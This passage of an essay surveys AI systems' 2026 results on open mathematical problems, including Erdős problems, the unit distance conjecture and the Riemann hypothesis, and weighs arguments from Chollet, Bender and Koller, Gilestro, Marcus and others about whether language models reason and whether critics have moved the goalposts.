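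At Christmas, AI was again credited with solving a problem that had already been solved. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 by 4 January, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

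A group of 11 mathematicians then set their own test, First Proof, with ten research problems to solve in a week. After the pilot round in February, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models, and outsiders couldn't see how they had done it.

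For the second round, in June, the organisers admitted only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is also how journals treat human papers (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten right. A system that used the same model but could consult other models when stuck got six or seven. The scores are ranges because some answers were borderline.

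By then an unreleased OpenAI model had already done something more impressive. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and grids do better. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number can never grow much faster than n, or more exactly that for any fixed δ > 0, however small, it eventually stays below

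n^(1 + δ)

Most mathematicians believed the conjectured bound, but on 20 May OpenAI announced a family of arrangements that beats it for some fixed δ. Its model had built them with tools from algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

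In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomial equations. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. They included the first construction of a non-sofic group, an object whose existence group theorists had long debated, and the first improvement since 1978 to a general limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*.

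OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release gave full solutions to 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The difference affects how far the number of primes below x can stray from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error to about x^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when x is 10¹⁶, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about √x, or 10⁸. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought even the October result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

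A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November. The communities accepted this machine-checked proof although nobody had read it. Torres notes that its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. A machine check of an unreadable proof now counted as stronger evidence that a theorem was true than a readable proof that had not been machine-checked.

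### Was the answer already in print?

Literature search explains what happened in October 2025 and with Problem 333, and much of what happened next. In January 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported on 700 of Bloom's problems. Its system had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. Scientific American cites a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao, according to which AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since October. Most of that help was literature search.

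It does not explain the unit distance result. Experts believed the conjecture, and nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof without identifying an earlier disproof. Specialists would probably have noticed a published disproof of something they believed, so their surprise is useful evidence that there wasn't one. The October release contains a similar case in quantum computing. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the answer to a problem he had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007 was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

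A weaker version of the explanation, that the models retrieve techniques rather than answers, is partly true. In June the First Proof graders found that the models were especially good at locating obscure references and trying familiar techniques on new problems. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

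Sauer also remarked that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" could be stretched to cover a model that finds that an old technique applies to a distant problem and works out the details. But it would then also cover a good deal of human mathematics, and would no longer predict that the models fail on problems unlike those they have seen.

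### Are the models only good at counterexamples?

An AI system might look like a great mathematician if it were merely good at finding counterexamples. To disprove a claim about all objects of some kind, it needs only one object that breaks the rule, and it can propose many candidates and test each. Gowers (2026) considered this possibility in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in early August. He wrote that models could also prove difficult statements, but that almost all the most famous problems they had solved were solved with counterexamples. His examples were non-sofic groups, the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and a problem in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in large structures.

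Gowers also showed that the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. N is therefore a counterexample to the statement "beyond every number there is an odd number that is not the sum of three primes". Nobody would describe the theorem that way, because the work lies in showing that large odd numbers are sums of three primes, and N follows from that proof. Sorting results sensibly requires asking which part of the statement was hard.

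The unit distance result fits the description only loosely. The model had to find a family of arrangements and then prove how many unit distances they contain for infinitely many n, which can't be done by testing candidates on a computer.

Later results have mostly settled the matter. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%, as solved by counterexample. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. The most famous, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved by a proof rather than a counterexample, as was the October problem about the zeta function.

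Gowers was probably right about the results he had seen, but the pattern did not last. If only 21% of AI results had been counterexamples, as in October, four randomly chosen results would all be counterexamples about 0.2% of the time (0.21⁴), although Gowers chose his four because they were prominent. That summer's models may have been better at finding counterexamples, or people may have tried them on problems that called for counterexamples.

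### Computation and human help

Computers have helped to prove theorems by enumeration since the four-colour theorem in 1976, and nobody took that as evidence that they reason. Enumeration is an unlikely explanation for the new results because they took so little computing. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports OpenAI's figure of under $2,000 for each of the August problems. Leech and colleagues put the October average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

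One of the October papers takes 62 pages to show that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That is perhaps 50,000 tokens, so the average budget would be enough for between 20 and 400 drafts of that length. A blind search through possible proofs would need vastly more, so the model must have been good at selecting which steps to try.

Computing power did matter in other ways. In First Proof, one model succeeded with a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to obtain the result on the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours. A model that can work for days without tiring will solve some problems that a person with the same ideas would give up on, but it must still be able to carry out the steps.

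The Riemann proof is the strongest example for the view that a human steered the AI. Alpöge is an expert, and he worked with Claude for months. The 17 million lines of Lean don't show which ideas were his, so the most famous result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than many of the lesser ones. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasted the proof with the October release, where most results came from a single prompt.

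Liam Price's results are also hard to attribute to human steering. By his own account, Price doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from the models. He asked one chatbot for a proof, gave the proof to a fresh copy to check, and repeated the process. He and Barreto had also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was open, so their prompts implied that the problem was easier than it was. Such prompts can make a model try harder, but they don't contain the idea for a proof. One of the pair's results, on Problem 1196, led to a paper with Terence Tao and other established mathematicians.

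### Could anyone have refuted the claims?

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, made a more general objection before any of the famous results. He argued that claims about reasoning in language models don't meet Karl Popper's condition that some observation could show a scientific statement to be false. Companies keep their training data private, so nobody can check whether a "new" result was in it, perhaps in another language. They update their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. They rarely publish the conversation that led to a discovery, which hides how much the human contributed, and they seldom report failures. Mossel asked them to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool to search it, the model, and the full transcript.

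No major result since then has met all four conditions, but some results address parts of the objection. The reporting of failures has improved most.

| Effort in 2026 | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 solved, 9 found in the literature |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 solved |
| First Proof, June | 10 | 6 or 7 solved by the best system |
| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | 10 solved |
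| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | Results on 372 |

The August announcement shows why Mossel wanted these numbers. OpenAI had tried other problems without success, and Understanding AI published a guess that it had solved at most 1% to 5% of those it tried. The October rate, on 4,000 open problems, was about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. A low rate is a reason not to rely on the model for any particular problem. It is a much weaker reason to discount the successes, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed.

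First Proof's June round addressed the problem of access to the models, since anyone could use ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. After the August announcement, users also got two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove that non-sofic groups exist, according to a comment thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This is weaker than a replication because the users already knew that the problem could be solved and which way the answer went. Transcripts remain scarce. OpenAI published its prompts, with a compressed summary of the model's attempts, for only ten of the 372 problems.

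Mossel is right that outsiders can't rule out a hidden source without the training data, but he goes too far in calling the claims irrefutable. Someone who knew where to look, but had no access to OpenAI's data, took only hours to refute the claim that GPT-5.2 was the first to solve Problem 333. For a famous problem, hundreds of specialists would recognise an earlier proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could in principle have sat unnoticed in a training set, but that possibility isn't worth taking seriously.

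His objection is stronger against the claim he was mainly addressing, that machines discover and reason in ways that resemble human reasoning. Neither a Lean certificate nor a success rate shows whether they do. Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that language models can now prove interesting theorems without help from any of his group's insights. That is evidence that imitating the human process, at least as his group understood it, was unnecessary.

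### From finding proofs to understanding them

By September 2026 leading mathematicians no longer disputed that AI could find proofs. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, had stopped working on them because he saw no point. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), which accepts that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They objected to how AI companies were using this ability. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that the race to solve them as a benchmark harms mathematics.

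They explained that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a company releases solutions faster than anyone can understand them, the theorems accumulate but the ideas may not spread. This argument doesn't imply that the models don't reason, and someone could accept all of it and still think that Astra reasons better than any living mathematician.

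The medallists' goal predates AI's success at an easier one. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." But mathematicians had not rewarded work on that basis. Bessis also quotes G. H. Hardy, who thought exposition was "work for second-rate minds". Bessis gives his own career as an example. He considers a pair of definitions his best work, but he owes his reputation to solving a classical problem.

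So the profession's stated goal stayed the same while its attitude to the evidence changed. Until 2026, anyone who proved a famous conjecture was also credited with understanding it, because nobody could produce the proof without that understanding. Once a machine could supply the proof, having one was no longer reliable evidence of understanding, much as passing the bar exam implies less about a language model than about a law graduate. Sanderson (2026), writing on Tao's blog, therefore proposed that a "motivated explanation", which makes clear why someone would think of each idea, should earn academic credit comparable to what new proofs have received.

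Gowers agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign. He argued that some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems, others the reverse, and that neither attitude is wrong. He had taken this position a quarter-century earlier in his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", so he had not adjusted it to suit AI. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him.

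Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medallists' objections would look worse with time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. The comparison supports accepting a theorem as true, but it is less reassuring about understanding, because many people each understood part of that proof as they wrote it. In October, Aaronson wrote that almost none of OpenAI's new proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

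His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had reason to try because one of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of approximate computation that she had worked on for as long as he had known her. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and a strange new construction at its centre. But when she asked Astra for precise bounds on one component, it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. A badly written proof is therefore weak evidence that the model can't explain its content, since it may be that nobody trained or asked the model to write for human readers.

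Aaronson consistently treated a proof's correctness and mathematicians' understanding of it as separate standards. In November he bet, on the strength of its Lean certificate, that the Riemann proof would stand. In the same post, he said mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expected to take years.

For at least one of the October results, it took weeks. OpenAI had proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of zero that would disturb the pattern of the primes, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify the argument. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Barreto shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally asks an AI system for the main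 ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and asks it questions when he gets stuck, as he might ask a human author.

The Riemann proof has been harder to understand. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright.

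## When were criteria changed after being met, and was the change justified?

Mathematicians used to take a proof of a famous conjecture as a sign that its author understood something new, but they stopped once machines could produce such proofs. People can have good reasons to revise a test, and the timing of a change doesn't show whether its reasons were good. Some observers nevertheless attribute every such change to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

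### The AI effect, from checkers to chess

The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics replied "that's not thinking". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter popularised a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later corrected this to say that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, a more serious charge because it implies that no machine could ever qualify.

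Chess is the standard example. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote that people use reasoning, search, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play chess. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could not play checkers.

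Chollet answered McCorduck in 2019 with the argument behind ARC. He argued that a person has to learn chess using general abilities that also apply to many other tasks, but developers can give a program the same skill without those abilities. He concluded that success at a single task cannot show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. In his view, people who complain of an AI effect attribute the engineers' intelligence to the program they produced.

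Learning that a program can pass a test without general intelligence can be a good reason to change one's mind about what a pass shows. In an invented example, an observer in 1990 thinks that a program with general intelligence would have a 50% chance of beating the world chess champion and a program without it would have a 1% chance. A win would then be 50 times as likely from a program with general intelligence, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. After 1997 the observer learns that fast search is enough to win and raises the second figure to 50%. The ratio falls to 1, so the observer can stop counting a win as evidence of general intelligence without redefining intelligence.

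Chollet's answer also predicts that skill acquired in this way will not carry over to new situations, and the game-playing systems of the time support this. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

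Chollet's claim that no single task could be enough is too strong. It assumes that developers can cover any task with examples, as they can for chess positions, but nobody can collect worked examples of a proof that does not exist yet. Chollet could reply that developers can still build in skill at mathematics in general, so a proof shows nothing about other subjects. That is fair, but it concedes that the system is very general within mathematics. He also compared a hand-written program to the ink and paper that record a proof, since the intelligence lay in the person who wrote it. This comparison does not fit a trained model that learns an unfamiliar game during the test, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, because the model itself does the learning.

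### Arguments that no output could be enough

Other critics hold that nothing a language model writes could show that it understands or reasons. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential version of this argument in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between a text and the speaker's intent, which lies outside the text, and argue that a system trained only on text can't learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across the things the words refer to.

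Bender and Koller also predicted that no pure language model would be able to complete "three plus five equals", which GPT-2 could not do. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could do such sums the same year. This shows that their definition of meaning is a poor guide to what a system trained on text can do, although it doesn't refute the definition.

The best reply to Bender and Koller's argument is that text preserves much of the structure of what it describes. Othello-GPT, trained on lists of moves, came to represent the state of the board internally. Bender and Koller could still deny that this internal board refers to a real one, but choosing a legal move requires only the structure. Their argument also applies only to systems trained on text alone. Developers now train models on images too, and reward them for programs that run and for correct answers.

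In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch words together "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning". In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro accepts this as a reasonable description of BERT and GPT-2 but objects to people still using it. The claim that models combine words haphazardly is empirical, and it does not fit Claude, which selected a rhyme before starting the line in Anthropic's experiments. The claim that they do so without reference to meaning depends on the argument from 2020.

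The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs Floridi's 2023 argument as two premises: intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only the form of texts. If both are true, language models lack intelligence whatever they do. The dispute therefore depends on the second premise, and Gilestro finds no observation in Floridi's work that would count against it. A defender who thinks Claude was processing only form when researchers swapped its internal representation of "Texas" for "California" could supply one by describing what an experiment on meaning would look like.

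Two papers from late 2025 make a similar argument about the word "reasoning". Højer supports his formal argument with experiments in which irrelevant changes to a problem altered models' answers. Yet he decides in advance that good results on such measures would show only stability. Failures on these tests can be evidence against reasoning only if successes are at least slight evidence for it.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi and three co-authors also treat successes and failures unequally. When a model beats people, they suggest it may have seen many similar examples, but when it makes mistakes that people with basic training avoid, they count this as a sign that it doesn't reason. They also describe better explanations from newer models as a more convincing imitation. They do make one testable claim, that people adapt to a puzzle with a twist unlike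 anything in the training data, while a model may fail. ARC-AGI-3 came close to testing this, and Astra finished nearly all the games.

### Do machines face a higher standard?

The opposite complaint is that critics excuse in people what they condemn in machines. It often draws on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky made in 1965 for speakers of a language. Gilestro argues along the same lines about early chatbots, which often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. Critics took this as proof that the models understood nothing, but the models received the word as tokens of several letters each and had no direct access to the individual letters. People can't multiply 347 by 892 at a glance either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication.

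The distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it can excuse any failure, so it needs evidence each time. Researchers have to identify the obstacle, remove it and find the ability. Taylor Webb's group did this when they let GPT-4 count with code and it then solved the altered analogies. ARC Prize also did this by letting Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves. In the sliding-tile experiments, researchers removed the obstacle of illegal moves but still did not find the ability.

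Comparisons with people can weaken the critics' case. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put questions that Gary Marcus had used against GPT-3 to a five-year-old. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is weak evidence, but few people would infer from her mistakes that she has no model of the world. Alexander also cites interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. In one, Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. His answer may reflect his idea of a sensible conversation more than his ability to draw the conclusion.

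The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013, in work on animal minds. It is the mistake of holding animals or machines to an unrealistic standard because of an inflated view of how people normally think. People, too, rely heavily on rules of thumb and pattern matching.

Gilestro's example is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues of how people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people, who were not experts, did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' results as an illusion of knowledge and said the people had used different indicators. The wording does look unequal, but their complaint was about how the models reached their ratings. A model that had simply absorbed the reputations of news outlets could match the experts without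 evaluating anything, and people could evaluate the sources and still score poorly.

### Gilestro's seven tests

Gilestro calls the general pattern the mimicry trap. A critic starts out convinced that some kind of being can't have an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic reclassifies it as imitation, so no evidence could change the critic's mind. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems so surprised white readers that eighteen prominent citizens examined her in 1772 to determine whether she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet".

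Gilestro offers seven questions for detecting the trap. He regards failing any one of the first three as enough to identify it. The other four count only when a critic uses the move systematically, since a single instance may be justified.

| Test | What to ask about the critic's position |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Would any evidence change the critic's mind? |
| Invisible absence | Does the critic say that something unobservable is missing? |
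| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow from what the system is, whatever it does? |
| Consistency | Would the critic apply the same standard to people? |
| Goalposts | Did the criteria change after a system met them? |
| Mechanism | Does the critic object to how the system does something, not to what it does? |
| Contamination | Does having learned from data disqualify a machine but not a person? |

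The second test has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that "real" intelligence requires an essence, E, with no effect on anything that anyone can observe. Then

P(evidence | E) = P(evidence | no E)

for every possible piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is always 1, and observers end up exactly as confident as they were at the start.

Gilestro also asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving as they have for five years, and to say at what point they would concede. The criterion must be operational, meaning that someone could test it and measure the outcome, and consistent, meaning that a person or an animal that met it would also get the credit. Sceptics must also state the criterion in advance and accept the result.

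The demand for consistency is too simple. The same rule for weighing evidence should apply to people and machines, but a particular result can carry different weight for each because they have different shortcuts available. A grandmaster's rating, for example, is strong evidence of general ability in a person and weak evidence in a program, for the reason Chollet gave. The comparison with Wheatley fails because researchers have repeatedly shown how a network could pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure, while nobody ever showed how a person without poetic ability could have written her poems.

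Scientists who study animals test the same suspicion with experiments. In 2017, Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target by letting them watch a demonstrator. When tested alone, the bees rolled the closest ball rather than the more distant one they had seen the demonstrator move, which suggests they were not merely copying.

A sceptic about language models can meet Gilestro's demand. A planning researcher could say, for example, that a model reasons if, given the rules of a puzzle written after its training and no tools, it makes no more errors per move on a 500-move solution than adults with pencil and paper. This test is operational, fair to people and possible to fix in advance. A sceptic can also say that the dispute is about something else. Gilestro lists seven respectable grounds for doubt, including that models have no bodies, no goals of their own and no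 part in the social practices that give promises and requests their meaning. Most of these concern meaning or agency, and someone could accept all seven and still agree that a model has a general procedure for solving equations.

Gilestro demands less of his own side than of his opponents. He thinks that people who deny that these AI systems are intelligent must now argue for that view. He also thinks researchers should ask which failures would justify lowering their estimate of the systems' intelligence, but he does not specify any.

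### Three changes of criterion

Niven and Kao were justified in revising the argument test in 2019, even though BERT's accuracy fell from near-human to chance on the new version. They had measured the shortcut in the original test before they removed it. The new version tested the same skill, and a person who could follow the arguments should have passed both. BERT could also have passed the new version, in which case Niven and Kao's case would have failed.

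*Summits and Goalposts* (2026) argues more generally that replacing a test is legitimate if the replacement comes with a theory and a risky prediction, a rule it borrows from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemy's followers, by contrast, added circles to their model of the heavens to fit each new observation, and predicted nothing new. *Summits and Goalposts* judges that the ARC benchmarks meet the rule, as the Neptune hypothesis did.

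That judgement dates from when the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and it still holds. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, and it plainly admitted its error when Astra's results contradicted this. Chollet had also said in December 2024 that the series would end once nobody could design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That rule could keep the question open for a long time, but he stated it in advance and a machine could meet it.

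Gilestro's main example of a criterion that people dropped without giving a reason is the Turing test. In a 2024 study, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, and GPT-4.5 later did well in Turing's original three-party version. Gilestro says that people who had treated the test as a meaningful threshold then redescribed it as a measure of deception or fluency, but he names none of them. Chollet, for one, had already rejected the test in 2019. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test. A model may pass in a friendly conversation with a member of the public and fail when an AI expert probes it aggressively, so two people can disagree about whether machines have passed without either having changed their standard.

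Floridi's record is a better example, because the statements come from the same person. According to Gilestro, in 2023 he based his verdict partly on models' failures at "simple mathematics". In December 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that models are not reliably accurate at complex maths, and that developers therefore add calculators. They did not explain why simple mathematics no longer mattered. Floridi could say that his argument rests on a definition and never depended on arithmetic, but then the early failures were not evidence for it either.

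Advocates have also overstated results, for example by continuing to cite OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4 on the bar exam after Eric Martínez's reanalysis disputed it. Gilestro opens *The Mimicry Trap* with the 90th percentile and complains that prominent critics conceded the performance but denied what it showed. He does not mention the reanalysis, though his argument depends only on GPT-4 having passed, which it did.

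Companies can also replace a hard criterion with one that measures something else. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, mention a 2024 news report that the company had tied a definition of the term to profit. A profit target can be measured and stated in advance, and it may work well enough in a contract. But it isn't evidence of what a model can do, because a company can meet it by selling products that aren't intelligent.

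### Gary Marcus's criteria since 2020

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, has stated his criteria publicly often enough for others to compare them. In January 2020 he published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and called the model "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 answered most of them correctly. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list of GPT-3's failures, most of which GPT-4 later got right. They concluded from the list that more data makes a model more fluent but not trustworthy.

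In 2022, in an exchange with Alexander, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had probably gone up, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. That year he also proposed five concrete tests for general intelligence, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and translating proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check.

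In early 2025 he listed mistakes that the free version of ChatGPT made in tables of US states and Canadian provinces. OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model, o1, that handled such tables much better. That June he endorsed Apple's puzzle results.

Marcus's main claim has hardly changed. He argues that predicting text does not produce a dependable model of the world, but his evidence has changed as each list of failures went out of date. This isn't quite moving the goalposts, but it does weaken his case. He explained the improvements by saying that larger models had seen more examples of how people use words. But if more text can fix a failure without giving the system a model of the world, the failure was never good evidence that this kind of training had reached its limit. Alexander made much the same point in 2022, when he noted that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem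 that later models would never solve.

Marcus's criteria also vary in quality. Finding some failures within a day is a poor criterion, because a determined questioner could find failures in any person's answers that quickly. Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. The five tests are much better, because each describes an achievement that outsiders could recognise.

### Positions by community

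The table sets earlier statements from seven communities beside later ones. The people named in it speak for themselves.

| Community | Earlier statement | Later statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers | 2019: McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen refuse a high score on an ordinary test set as proof that BERT learned the task | July 2026: Linzen asks that a system apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it | The demand moved from avoiding shortcuts to carrying out long procedures |
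| Planning researchers | 2024: Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan by themselves | July 2026: Kambhampati places reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning | He now gives partial credit |
| Cognitive scientists | 2023: Webb, Holyoak and Lu accept success on analogy problems as evidence | September 2026: Beger, Yi and Mitchell ask models to use a rule in five further ways | For Mitchell's group, a right answer is no longer enough |
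| Interpretability researchers | 2022: Li and colleagues accept a probe backed by an intervention | 2025: Sutter and colleagues refuse a perfect fit from an unrestricted map | The map from network to algorithm now needs its own defence |
| Philosophers | 2023: Floridi denies that models have any intelligence, however good their text | January 2026: Rapaport says that models may not be intelligent, and that how people treat them matters more | Little; the dispute is largely about definitions |
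| Mathematicians | July 2025: Litt finds it far from clear that AI will soon prove the Riemann hypothesis | September 2026: 25 Fields medallists accept that models can solve major open problems, but not that this amounts to understanding | They accept the ability and dispute its value |
| AI companies | 2023: OpenAI presents exam results | July 2026: OpenAI's Bubeck cites a proof of an open problem as human-like reasoning | The evidence became much stronger, and so did the claim |

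### What the surveys add

A 2022 survey suggests that Bender and Koller's position was neither a fringe view nor a consensus among researchers in natural language processing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the views of 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, including 61% of those in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. For models that also learn from images or other data, 67% overall agreed. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some researchers believed that a model could acquire an ability that such tests could not detect.

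Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess their peers' views. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Enthusiasts for scale had evidently made the field look far more convinced than it was. The sample over-represented Americans, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter, which may also have shaped their guesses.

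Højer and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 83% considered reasoning relevant to intelligence, and 59% said that current language models lacked this ability. Only 29% called the models intelligent. About 56% of students agreed that the models were intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed, but the survey can't show whether the goal shaped the belief or the reverse.

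In the same survey, 62% said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Generalisation tests, such as ARC, had the most support of the options offered, at 37%. Most of these researchers could not have changed their criteria after AI met them, because they did not think an adequate test existed.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence heard from 475 people for its report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Digital Journal contrasted that result with predictions by company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought general intelligence could come as early as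 2026. The respondents and the company leaders were partly answering different questions, since companies were by then training reasoning models as well as scaling up.

All three surveys closed before any language model had won an olympiad gold medal or proved a famous conjecture, so they can't show how many researchers have since changed their minds.

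## What does this record teach about forecasting what AI will do?

Forecasts are easier to check than surveys of what people think of current models, because the forecaster states a probability or a number before anyone knows the result. Since 2021 several groups have forecast what scores AI systems would reach by particular dates, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the forecasts were too low, but some were nearly exact and a few were much too high.

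### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

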